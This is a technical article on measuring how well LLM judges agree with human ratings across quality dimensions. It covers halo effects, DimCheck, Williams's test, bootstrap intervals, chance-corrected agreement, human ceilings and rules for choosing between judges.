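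Errors by human raters could also produce a gap. If a rater accidentally gives a coherent and otherwise good summary a 2 for coherence, the summary is likely to end up in the diverging group, and a judge that correctly gives it a 4 will appear to be wrong. Li and Chaturvedi found that human raters agreed with each other about equally well in both groups, which is evidence against this explanation, though it doesn't rule out errors that the raters share.

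### Removing irrelevant remarks with DimCheck

Li and Chaturvedi's remedy is DimCheck, the editing method described earlier. A model deletes remarks from a judge's analysis that don't bear on the dimension being scored, working through the other dimensions one at a time. When the judge is scoring relevance, for example, the model first removes remarks that concern only consistency, then those about only coherence, then those about only fluency. The judge then reads the edited analysis and the text and gives a new score.

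In one case, Qwen3-32B scored how well a story matched its prompt. Its analysis included remarks that the story lacked a clear structure and jumped between disjointed events, and it gave a 2. With those remarks removed, it gave a 3, the same as the human rating.

| Model | Mean gap before | Mean gap with DimCheck | Mean τ on diverging texts before | Mean τ on diverging texts with DimCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
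| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.183 | 0.164 | 0.328 | 0.342 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.161 | 0.142 | 0.320 | 0.329 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.164 | 0.139 | 0.325 | 0.339 |

Most of the gap remains, and on SummEval the gaps are still significant on all four dimensions for all three models. Despite all the deletions, DimCheck changed fewer than 10% of the scores. The judge still sees the whole text when it gives the new score, so other dimensions can influence that score without appearing in the written analysis.

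Two simpler methods did not reliably reduce the gap. Telling the judge not to base its score on other dimensions changed the mean gap by 0.003 or less. Having it score each text five times and taking the most common score raised the mean τ but also widened the gap for all three models. With Gemma, τ rose from 0.404 to 0.419 and the gap from 0.161 to 0.168. Someone comparing only the mean τ would prefer repeated scoring to DimCheck, which left the mean τ almost unchanged.

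Because the editing is slow, Li and Chaturvedi also trained Llama 3.1 8B to make all the deletions in one step. This cut the editing time by about 85%, used one graphics card instead of four, and kept most of the benefit, but they tested it only on SummEval.

### Judges that group the dimensions differently

Current judges may separate dimensions better than GPT-3.5 did. Haldar and colleagues examined whether Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 separate dimensions like SummEval's experts or like its crowd workers, who barely distinguished them. For each judge, and for the experts and the crowd workers, they treated the scores on two dimensions as if they came from two raters and calculated Krippendorff's α between them. A high α means that the judge or group barely separates the two dimensions.

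| Source of scores | Mean α over six pairs of dimensions | Mean α ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

By this measure, both judges separate the dimensions about as sharply as the experts, but they group them differently. In the experts' ratings, coherence correlates with relevance (0.52) and consistency with fluency (0.43), while all the other pairs have slightly negative correlations. Gemma's scores correlate most strongly for coherence and fluency (0.53) and most negatively for consistency and fluency (−0.42). Qwen separates consistency from the other three dimensions, which are weakly correlated with one another. A judge can therefore give the dimensions clearly different scores without distinguishing them the way people do.

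α makes the dimensions look more separate than a correlation would, because it also falls when scores on one dimension are generally higher than on the other. If a judge gave only 1s and 2s for fluency and a consistency score exactly three points higher each time, the two scores would correlate perfectly but α would be negative. Both judges did give much lower scores for fluency than for consistency. The two measures also differ widely for the experts' fluency and coherence ratings, where Hu and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.38 but Haldar and colleagues report an α of −0.17.

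Haldar and colleagues also broke down each model's internal activations into features. For each quality dimension, they selected the features that were active mainly on summaries the experts rated high, or mainly on those they rated low. When they selected features for the same dimension from two halves of the data, the two sets overlapped by 0.86 for Gemma and 0.83 for Qwen. For two different dimensions, the overlap was only 0.62 for Gemma and 0.40 for Qwen.

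The models therefore contain information that distinguishes the dimensions, but Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show the models use it when scoring. Some of the difference between feature sets would appear even if the dimension named in the prompt had no effect on the models, because the features were selected using the experts' ratings, which differ between dimensions.

### Halo in judges and in human raters

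*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* notes that researchers have documented halo in human ratings since 1920. The pre-registered essay-scoring audit in *LLM Judges as Raters* found that whether LLM judges show more halo than people depends heavily on how it is measured.

The audit used a statistical model to estimate each essay's quality, each rater's severity and each trait's difficulty. It then subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones and correlated these residuals across traits. Positive correlations mean that a rater who is unexpectedly generous to an essay on one trait tends to be generous to it on the others too.

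In the planned comparison, twelve LLM judges scored Brazilian essays, and their residuals correlated at 0.26 on average. The human baseline, from trained raters of two sets of English essays, averaged 0.15, so the judges appeared to show more halo. The difference only just exceeded the audit's preset margin of 0.10.

A follow-up check reversed the result. Eleven of the judges scored the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and all the scores for each set of essays went into a single model.

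| Essay set | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' halo rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, although their ratings had not changed. The likely reason is that the model's estimate of an essay's quality depends on whose scores go into it. Suppose a human rater gives an essay 4 on every trait. If the estimate comes mainly from that rater's scores, the model also predicts 4s and leaves no residual. If the estimate also includes eleven judges who gave the essay 3s, the model predicts scores closer to 3, and the rater has a positive residual on every trait. The statistic counts this as halo even if the rater is right about the essay.

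The audit does not settle whether judges or people show more halo. The follow-up check was planned only after the first result was known, and both comparisons are sensitive to the calibration.

Scoring each trait in a separate call reduced halo in the audit. Across six inexpensive judges, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. Li and Chaturvedi found no reliable benefit from separate calls with CorrGap, but they used different models and texts, and their judges wrote an analysis before scoring.

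Most of these tests use human ratings as the standard, so halo in those ratings also affects how researchers assess a judge. Suppose true coherence and true fluency are uncorrelated with variance 1, and a rater's coherence rating is 0.8 times true coherence plus 0.6 times true fluency. A judge that measured coherence perfectly would correlate with the rating at 0.8, while a judge with exactly the same halo as the rater would correlate at 1, despite being worse at separating coherence from fluency.

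## Deciding whether a loss on one dimension is real

X-Eval's correlation with human ratings of informativeness was 0.582 without its second training stage and helper verdicts, and 0.480 with them. Both figures come from FED's 125 conversations, and another 125 would have given different figures. The drop could mean that the judge got worse, but it could also come from an unlucky sample or training run. Liu and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests for their correlations, so readers have to estimate the uncertainty themselves.

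### A confidence interval for each correlation

A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. The standard method for correlations, the Fisher transformation, first stretches the scale so that errors have about the same size everywhere:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

It then adds and subtracts 1.96 × c/√(n − 3), where n is the number of texts, and converts both results back to correlations. The constant c is 1 for Pearson's r and √(1 + r²/2) for Spearman's ρ.

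A correlation of 0.582 gives z = 0.665. With c = 1, the margin on z is 1.96/√122 = 0.177, so the interval for the correlation runs from 0.45 to 0.69. The interval for 0.480 runs from 0.33 to 0.60. X-Eval's figures are Spearman correlations, so their intervals are slightly wider, at 0.44 to 0.69 and 0.32 to 0.61.

The two intervals overlap a great deal, but this does not show that the fall is noise. Overlap is too strict a criterion even for judges tested on separate samples, because it allows for both errors being large and in opposite directions at once. On the z scale, the two intervals would separate only if the gap exceeded 0.355, while a proper test for independent samples needs a gap of 0.251. (The actual gap is 0.142.)

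The samples here are also not independent, because both versions of X-Eval scored the same conversations and Liu and colleagues compared them with the same ratings. If many of those conversations happen to be hard to judge for informativeness, both correlations fall together and the difference between them hardly changes. For this reason, *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment* (Graham and Baldwin, 2014) calls separate confidence intervals not particularly meaningful for comparing two metrics.

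A separate p-value for each correlation doesn't show whether the two correlations differ, either. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* gives the example of two metrics that correlate at 0.70 and 0.72 with 500 human judgements. Both correlations are clearly above zero, but the difference between them could still be due to chance.

### Williams's test

Graham and Baldwin recommend a test that Evan Williams published in 1959 for two correlations that share a variable. In this case the shared variable is the human ratings. Let r₁₃ and r₂₃ be the two judges' correlations with the ratings and r₁₂ the correlation between the judges' own scores. Then

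t = (r₁₃ − r₂₃) √[(n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁₃ + r₂₃)²(1 − r₁₂)³]

K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² + 2r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃

With 125 texts, t must exceed 1.98 for significance at the usual 5% level. Liu and colleagues do not report how closely the two versions of X-Eval agree with each other, so r₁₂ is unknown, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Correlation between the two judges | t | p | Rough 95% interval for the loss |
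|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.79 | 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 3.12 | 0.002 | 0.04 to 0.17 |

The loss is significant if the correlation between the two versions' scores, r₁₂, is about 0.76 or more. The more similar their scores are, the more errors they share, and the less likely a difference of 0.102 is to arise by chance. The two published correlations allow r₁₂ to be anywhere from −0.43 to 0.99. The versions share a base model and a first training stage, which suggests a high correlation, but the helper verdict may have changed many scores. Calculating r₁₂ from both sets of scores would settle the question.

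The last column is worth reporting even when the test finds no significant difference. If the judges correlate at 0.7, the data are consistent with both no loss and a loss of 0.2, so 125 conversations are too few to tell whether there is a loss.

The loss on coherence in Topical-Chat, from 0.642 to 0.622, is much smaller. With 360 replies and r₁₂ = 0.9, t is only 1.1, so the loss is not significant. It would be significant only if the two versions correlated at about 0.97 or higher. Detecting a loss half as large takes roughly four times as many texts.

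With few texts, even a large difference between two judges' correlations with human ratings can fail to reach significance. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) applies Williams's test to 40 paired dialogues. Two LLM judges correlated with one human rater at 0.309 and 0.552, and the difference just missed significance (p = 0.053). The difference between the weaker judge and BLEU was larger (0.309 versus 0.015), but the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.18). Under the test's formula, these values imply that the two LLMs correlated with each other at roughly 0.6, while the weaker LLM and BLEU correlated at less than 0.1.

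Graham and Baldwin warn against ranking judges by how many others they significantly outperform. The test is more sensitive for similar judges, so a judge that resembles many others would have an unfair advantage. In their tests on a 2012 translation contest, the share of metric pairs with a significant difference ranged from 3% for Czech-to-English to 82% for English-to-French. The metric with the highest correlation for Spanish-to-English was not significantly better than the next four.

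They used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in a direction chosen beforehand and needs a t of about 1.66 here. That suits someone who sets out to show that a new metric beats BLEU. A reader who notices a loss while looking through a table did not choose the direction beforehand, so they should use the two-sided threshold.

Williams's test also assumes Pearson correlations and normally distributed scores. Applying it to Spearman's ρ treats ranks as if they were normal scores, and the t values in the table are probably a little too high. Most dimensions in FED have three-point scales, so averages of a few ratings can take only a limited number of values. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) found that neither metric scores nor human ratings were generally normal in the summarisation datasets they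 used. They also doubt that the test suits input-level correlations, which are averages of many separate correlations.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap needs neither assumption. It estimates how much a result would vary by drawing new samples from the data at hand. For two judges of SummEval summaries, the steps are:

1. Draw 100 articles at random from the 100 in the dataset, putting each one back after drawing it. Some articles will appear twice or more and others not at all.
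2. For each article drawn, take all 16 summaries with their human ratings and both judges' scores.
3. Calculate each judge's correlation on the dimension in question, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

If the whole interval lies below zero, sampling error probably doesn't explain the loss. The judges' scores stay paired throughout, so the method accounts for how closely they agree without calculating r₁₂.

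Drawing individual summaries instead of articles treats the 16 summaries of each article as unrelated, which usually makes the interval too narrow. For the same reason, the units in Topical-Chat should be the 60 conversation contexts, not the 360 replies. FED's conversations have no shared source, so each conversation is a unit.

Drawing only articles at random assumes that the 16 summarisation systems stay the same. Someone who plans to use the judge on new systems should draw systems at random too. Deutsch and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeatedly splitting both the systems and the articles in half. They calculated a 95% interval for one metric's correlation on one half and checked whether it contained the correlation on the other half. The table shows how often it did on SummEval.

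| What the bootstrap draws at random | Input-level correlation | System-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Articles only | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Systems only | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Deutsch and colleagues aim for intervals that contain the second half's correlation 95% of the time, and they prefer drawing both articles and systems. But that correlation is itself a noisy estimate, and a correct 95% interval for the true value would contain a second, equally noisy estimate only about 83% of the time. Judged against 83%, drawing only articles still gives intervals that are too narrow for new systems, while drawing both gives intervals that are somewhat too wide.

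They also tested a permutation method, which randomly swaps the two judges' standardised scores for individual summaries and counts how often the swapped data give a larger difference than the real data. In their simulations, it detected true differences more often than the bootstrap or Williams's test.

Human ratings are the expensive part of a larger sample, but system-level correlations can be estimated more precisely without collecting more of them. The judge can score extra texts on its own, which makes each system's average score more exact. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports that scoring the full test sets narrowed the confidence intervals by 14% and 12% on two datasets when the bootstrap resampled both systems and articles, and by 1% and 6% when it resampled only systems. Extra judge scores don't help with per-text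 correlations, which need a human rating for each text.

### Training runs and repeated scoring

Resampling texts shows whether one particular trained judge is worse than another. If the question is whether a training method makes judges worse on a dimension, the random seed is another source of chance variation. It sets things such as the order of the examples, so two judges trained the same way can differ on every dimension.

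Suppose a judge's correlation varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03. (This figure is invented, since neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues report one.) If researchers train m copies with each method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

0.03 × √(2/m)

With one trained copy of each judge, the error is 0.042. The loss of 0.102 on informativeness would be 2.4 times this error, but the loss of 0.020 on coherence would be only half of it. Five copies of each judge would cut the error to 0.019. Zhang and colleagues did better than most here because they averaged ten trained copies of FineD-Eval.

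A developer choosing between joint and separate training needs to train with several seeds, as well as test on enough texts, because results can vary between training runs. Someone who downloads a finished judge can ignore this variation, since the weights will not change.

The scores of prompted LLMs also vary between runs. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that their bootstrap does not capture this variation, because it resamples texts and, for one of their three datasets, they had only one score per text from each judge. The bootstrap would capture it if every text were scored several times and each bootstrap sample used one of the runs, drawn at random.

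### Testing several dimensions at once

Liu and colleagues compared the two versions of X-Eval on six dimensions of FED conversations. Even if the second stage had changed nothing, a reader who tested each dimension at the 5% level would have a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of finding at least one significant difference. Including the five dimensions for single replies raises the chance to 43%. Both figures assume that the tests are independent, which is not quite true.

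The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With six dimensions, the p-value must be below 0.0083, which corresponds to a t of about 2.68. The loss on informativeness would be significant only if the two versions correlated at about 0.87 or more, instead of 0.76.

Bonferroni guards against even one false alarm, so it misses many real losses when there are many dimensions. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

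p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/m) × 0.05

Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, we find the largest p-value at or below its threshold, then accept that loss and all those with smaller p-values. If six dimensions have p-values of 0.004, 0.014, 0.022, 0.11, 0.35 and 0.70, the first three thresholds are 0.008, 0.017 and 0.025, so we accept the first three losses. With Bonferroni, we would accept only the first.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can matter a lot. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each of 40 judges of medical answers matched human ratings better than chance. Eleven passed at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about two, and six still passed after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

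Someone who chooses one dimension before seeing any results does not need to correct for the others. A correction is necessary when a dimension was singled out because it had the largest fall in the table, as informativeness was here.

### Losses that depend on the coefficient

On Topical-Chat, the Pearson correlation between UniEval's naturalness scores and human ratings fell from 0.480 with joint training to 0.444 with sequential training, while the Spearman correlation rose from 0.512 to 0.514. Zhong and colleagues calculated both correlations from the same scores and report them in the same table.

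Only Pearson's r depends on the spacing of the scores, so sequential training may have changed how UniEval spaces them while leaving their order about equally good. The Pearson loss may also be noise, since t would be only 1.7 if the two versions' scores correlated at 0.9.

A few unusual items can produce the same conflict. Graham and Baldwin show two translation metrics that both have a ρ of 0.965 over the systems in a contest, but one has an r of 0.881 and the other has an r of 0.971. Most of the difference in r came from the system with the lowest human score.

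The choice of correlation coefficient can also change the ranking of a whole set of judges. In a preliminary test on SummEval, Hu and colleagues compared seven LLM judges. GPT-4 Turbo ranked first and Phi-4-14B third by Pearson's r (0.625 and 0.564), but they swapped places by Spearman's ρ (0.513 and 0.532).

The choice of coefficient should depend on how the scores will be used. Someone who uses a judge to pick the better of several texts needs the right order, so a loss in Pearson's r alone does little harm. If the scores will be averaged, their spacing matters. It is best to choose the coefficient before calculating the results, because afterwards it is easy to prefer the one that hides an unwelcome loss.

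### Tied ratings and narrow ranges

Ties in the human ratings can make a judge look worse for noticing more. Suppose people give eight texts a 5 for consistency and two texts a 1. An old judge gives the eight a high score and the two a low one, so its Kendall's τ_b is 1. A new judge also ranks all eight good texts above the two bad ones, but gives every text a slightly different score. Its τ_b is

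16 / √(16 × 45) = 0.60

because 16 pairs are in the right order and the human ratings tie the other 29 of the 45. The new judge has made no mistake that the ratings could reveal. Its finer distinctions might be meaningless, or they might be right, as Hu and colleagues point out, because a five-point scale puts texts of different quality at the same level. The organisers of the main translation contest avoided this penalty for some years with a variant of Kendall's τ that, as the *Survey* explains, counts only pairs with a clear difference in the human judgements.

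A narrow range of ratings lowers every judge's correlation. If the judge's errors stay the same size but the standard deviation of the human ratings shrinks by a factor u, a correlation of r becomes

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

For r = 0.6 and u = 0.5, r′ is 0.35. A judge's correlation on consistency can therefore appear to fall by 0.25 just because the test summaries were better. Two judges tested on the same texts are scored over the same range of ratings, so the range alone cannot make one look worse than the other. But SummEval's consistency ratings span a narrow range, so the comparison depends on the few summaries with serious errors.

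### Agreement by chance

Many recent studies ask judges yes-or-no questions and report the percentage of verdicts that match human ones. When one answer is much more common than the other, this percentage can fall while the judge improves. Suppose people label 950 of 1,000 texts safe. A judge that labels every text safe agrees with them on 95.0%. A judge that finds 25 of the 50 unsafe texts but wrongly flags 40 safe ones agrees on only 93.5%.

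Cohen's κ and Krippendorff's α correct for the agreement that chance would produce. For κ the formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first judge's raw agreement is 95.0%, but its chance agreement is also 95.0%, so its κ is 0. The second judge's raw agreement is 93.5% and its chance agreement is 89.15%, so its κ is 0.40. The second judge is better despite its 1.5-point lower raw agreement, because it finds half the unsafe texts while the first finds none.

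Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure on real verdicts in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). Six LLMs judged a chatbot's responses on six criteria, including whether the response was a refusal and whether it was safe. Some requests were for things like financial advice or hiring decisions, and others concerned violence or crime. The figures below measure how well the LLMs agreed with one another on the English responses. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

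| Criterion and type of request | Matching verdicts | Krippendorff's α | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, advice and decisions | 99.77% | 0.40 | 99.6% |
| Refusal, violence and crime | 95.47% | 0.90 | 55% |
| Safety, advice and decisions | 73.77% | −0.04 | 75% |

The judges' verdicts matched most often on refusals of requests for advice. Nearly all of those matches were shared answers of "no", because the chatbot almost never refused to give advice. Agreement measured by α was much higher for refusals in the violence and crime group than for refusals to give advice. The judges agreed slightly less often than chance would predict on whether the advice was safe.

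Chance-corrected measures can also mislead, because a low α on a small or one-sided set of texts is weak evidence of a bad judge. The 0.40 in the first row depends on a handful of "refusal" verdicts out of about 1,800, so one or two different verdicts could change it greatly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both measures. A study by He and colleagues contains an extreme case, in which six people rated how well messages describing software changes explained the reason for each change. On the 85 messages where all six gave the same rating, Claude Opus 4.8 had an α of −0.03, which He and colleagues attribute to the skewed distribution of the scores.

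### Human ceilings

A correlation of 0.48 may be poor on one dimension and nearly as good as possible on another, depending on how consistently people rate it. The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between texts instead of raters' errors. If two raters are equally good and make independent errors, the correlation between them equals the reliability of one rater. For the average of k raters, reliability rises to

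kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

where R is the reliability of one.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared five LLM judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, with human ratings of 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Three people rated each answer. On task quality, which concerns requirements that a rater can check, the ratings of pairs of people correlated at 0.474. The judges' average correlation was 0.418 with a single person's ratings and 0.519 with the mean of all three. The judges' scores were the same in both cases, so the whole increase comes from averaging, which reduces noise in the human ratings.

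The correction for attenuation removes this effect by dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, as in the subscore test. One rater has a reliability of 0.474 and the mean of three has 0.730:

0.418 / √0.474 = 0.61

0.519 / √0.730 = 0.61

The formula also shows that a judge can correlate with a human rater more strongly than another person does. A judge that measured task quality perfectly would correlate with one rater at √0.474 = 0.69, compared with 0.474 for a second person, whose ratings also contain errors. The term "human ceiling" is therefore slightly misleading, though agreement between people remains a useful standard for whether a judge can stand in for a person.

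To compare judges with people fairly, Mukherjee and colleagues used single raters for both:

| Dimension | Two people | Judge and person | Judge as a share of human agreement | Judge after correction for attenuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% | 0.61 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% | 0.35 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% | 0.40 |

People also agree less on the second and third dimensions, but this explains only a small part of the judges' lower correlations there. If human error were the only cause, the last column would be the same in every row. The judges agreed with one another about as well as people did on these two dimensions (0.356 and 0.349), so agreement among several LLMs would have been a misleading sign of quality.

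Correcting for attenuation does not make a loss more certain. If the reliability of FED's informativeness ratings were 0.6, the correction would change X-Eval's fall from 0.582 to 0.480 into a fall from 0.75 to 0.62. The uncertainty grows by the same factor, so the significance stays about the same. The correction also assumes that raters' errors are independent. When all raters let fluency influence their coherence ratings, the correction treats this shared bias as real quality.

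### How pooled labels flatter judges

Most studies combine several ratings of a text into one label, usually the mean or median, and then compare the judge's agreement with that label to the agreement between individual people. This gives the judge an easier target. In the example above, the judges appear to do better than people because their agreement with the mean of three raters (0.519) is higher than the agreement between individual people (0.474), but the judges agree with any single person less well than another person does.

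He and colleagues examined this problem in three sets of ratings, which covered code summaries, descriptions of software changes and code readability. For a matched human baseline, they compared each rater's ratings with the median of the other raters' ratings. On readability, Mistral Large agreed with the pooled label at an α of 0.28, which was higher than the agreement among the nine raters (0.23) but lower than the matched baseline (0.40). The shortfall against the matched baseline was not significant. The best judge from each of the three original studies scored below the matched baseline on every dimension.

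Even when the judge and the humans are compared against the same target, the way items are selected can distort the comparison. On code summaries whose three raters all disagreed about how adequately the summary covered the code, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the raters' median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the matched human figure was close to 0. But He and colleagues had selected these summaries because the raters disagreed, which forces human agreement down without constraining the judge's score in the same way. To check this, they put one of the human raters in the judge's place and used the other two to select the disputed summaries. That rater then had a lead of 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, larger than GPT-4 Turbo's lead in the same set-up (0.26 and 0.30).

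The study's descriptions of software changes are also a good test case for a loss on one dimension. People rated how well each description captured what had changed and how well it explained why. He and colleagues compared GPT-4, the judge from the original study, with newer models. They also calculated a second measure, which gives more weight to descriptions on which people agree. It is 0 for random scoring and 1 for typical human agreement.

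| Judge | What changed (α) | Why (α) | What changed (second measure, 95% interval) | Why (second measure, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.746 (0.64 to 0.83) | 0.869 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.791 (0.70 to 0.87) | 0.757 (0.69 to 0.82) |

The mean α barely differs between the judges (0.58 and 0.57), but Claude Opus 4.8 is better on "what changed" and worse on "why". Neither difference counts under the cautious rule used by He and colleagues, who rank two judges only if their intervals do not overlap. But the widths of the intervals suggest that the loss on "why" is real. Even if the two judges' errors were independent, that loss would be about 2.6 standard errors, while the gain on "what changed" would be only 0.7. A paired bootstrap on the 400 messages would probably confirm the loss.

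Part of the loss may still come from how the model and prompt were chosen. The original study picked GPT-4 and its prompt as the best of several combinations, so luck probably helped GPT-4's score a little. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to use the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4.

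## Reporting results by dimension and choosing between judges

As judges of descriptions of software changes, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.8 had similar mean agreement with people, but each agreed with people more than the other did on one of the two dimensions. A report should give results for each dimension so that readers can choose a judge for their own purpose.

### What a report should contain

A report that compares a judge with its alternatives should include:

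- The definition of the overall number, because the four common versions can rank the same judges differently.
- The correlation on every dimension, because a rising average can hide a loss.
- The paired difference from the best alternative on each dimension, with its interval, because a weak baseline flatters any judge and a difference without an interval may be noise.
- The human ceiling on each dimension, because a correlation of 0.45 is poor where people agree closely and good where they don't.
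- The table of cross-correlations, because a score labelled "coherence" may mostly track something else.
- The number of texts and of trained copies (seeds), because these determine which kinds of chance variation the intervals cover.

Recent guidelines include several of these items. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating what randomness the intervals represent, such as the sample of texts or repeated runs of the judge, and keeping scores paired when resampling. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends deciding whether the target is a single response or a whole system before selecting a judge, and retesting the selected judge on data not used to select it.

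The longest list is in *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), which has 45 questions for anyone using an LLM judge. They cover topics such as how the final score is computed and why, which prompts and models the researchers tried, and whether the report includes non-aggregated results. The question about baselines doesn't require a comparison with the best one on each dimension, although that comparison revealed UniEval's losses.

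### The template for two invented judges

Suppose a team is considering replacing its old summary judge with a new one. It tests one trained copy of each on 400 summaries of different articles, each rated by three people. On every dimension, the correlation between the two judges' scores is 0.7. Each judge's overall number is the unweighted mean of its Pearson correlations with the human ratings on the four dimensions. The human ceiling is the correlation of a fourth rater with the mean of the other three.

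| Dimension | Old judge | New judge | Difference (95% interval) | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | 0.70 |
| Consistency | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.12 (0.06 to 0.18) | 0.65 |
| Fluency | 0.40 | 0.44 | +0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.45 |
| Relevance | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.14) | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.500 | 0.535 | +0.035 | 0.60 |

The new judge has the higher mean but is clearly worse on coherence, and this difference stays significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests. The intervals account only for variation from the choice of texts, not for differences between training runs.

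The cross-correlations below give the old judge's figure first and the new judge's second.

| Judge's score for | Human coherence | Human consistency | Human fluency | Human relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.28 / 0.34 | 0.30 / 0.28 | 0.38 / 0.55 |
| Consistency | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.30 / 0.36 |
| Fluency | 0.29 / 0.30 | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.44 | 0.24 / 0.26 |
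| Relevance | 0.36 / 0.38 | 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.50 / 0.58 |

The new judge's coherence score correlates more strongly with human ratings of relevance (0.55) than with human ratings of coherence (0.50). A fix might start with the training data, for example with examples that damage coherence and relevance in nearly the same way.

### Five rules for choosing

The same results can favour either judge, depending on the rule.

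| Rule | Old judge | New judge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 0.500 | 0.535 | New |
| Weighted mean (0.55 on coherence, 0.15 on each of the others) | 0.540 | 0.521 | Old |
| Best worst dimension | 0.40 (fluency) | 0.44 (fluency) | New |
| The same, as a share of the human ceiling | 77% (consistency) | 71% (coherence) | Old |
| Dominance | Behind on three dimensions | Behind on one | Neither |
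| No loss greater than 0.05 | Already in use | Coherence loss may reach 0.16 | Old |

Choosing the judge with the highest mean works for a rough comparison of many judges when all dimensions matter equally. A weighted mean is better for someone with known priorities, such as an editor who mainly wants to catch badly organised summaries. If the other three dimensions share the remaining weight equally, the old judge has the higher weighted mean whenever coherence has a weight above 0.44.

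Choosing the judge with the better score on its weakest dimension makes sense when the judge screens texts for any serious fault, since a judge that misses one kind of fault would let bad texts through. But raw correlations make fluency look like the weakest dimension for both judges, mostly because people agree less about it. When correlations are measured against the human ceiling, the new judge's weakest dimension is coherence, and this rule favours the old judge.

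Dominance suits developers who don't know their users' priorities. Its drawback is that it often gives no answer, as it does here.

A maximum tolerated loss suits a team whose users already rely on the old judge's scores. Those users may welcome improvements on other dimensions, but not if the coherence scores they use every day become much less accurate.

### Setting the tolerated loss

Statisticians call this last rule a non-inferiority test and the tolerated loss its margin. With a margin of 0.05, the new judge passes on a dimension only if the whole interval for the difference lies above −0.05. Fluency passes, although the new judge may be slightly worse there. An observed loss of 0.03 with an interval from −0.09 to 0.03 would fail, because the interval includes losses larger than 0.05.

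If two judges like these were equally good at coherence, the team would need roughly 1,200 texts for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 0.05. If an equally good judge had an 80% chance of passing the test on each of four dimensions, and the tests were independent, it would pass all four only 41% of the time.

Companies face a similar decision when they test product changes. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes a rule that accepts a change if at least one success metric is significantly better and every "guardrail" metric is significantly non-inferior. For judges, the guardrails would be all the dimensions that people use. Requiring every guardrail to pass doesn't raise the risk of accepting a bad judge, because the test on the dimension where it is worse would still have to give the wrong result. But looking for a gain on any of several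 dimensions does require a correction for multiple tests.

The same kind of test can help decide whether an LLM may replace a human rater. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, repeatedly draw several human ratings for each item, swap one for the LLM's rating and compare the agreement within the two panels. The LLM passes if the swap doesn't reduce agreement by more than a margin, which is

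ε = c (k₀/k)(1 − R)

Here R is the agreement among the human raters, k is the panel size and k₀ is the panel size for which the researchers set c. The default c of 0.1 allows human disagreement to grow by a tenth. If k equals k₀, the margin is 0.02 when human agreement is 0.8 and 0.07 when it is 0.3, so the test is stricter on dimensions that people rate more consistently.

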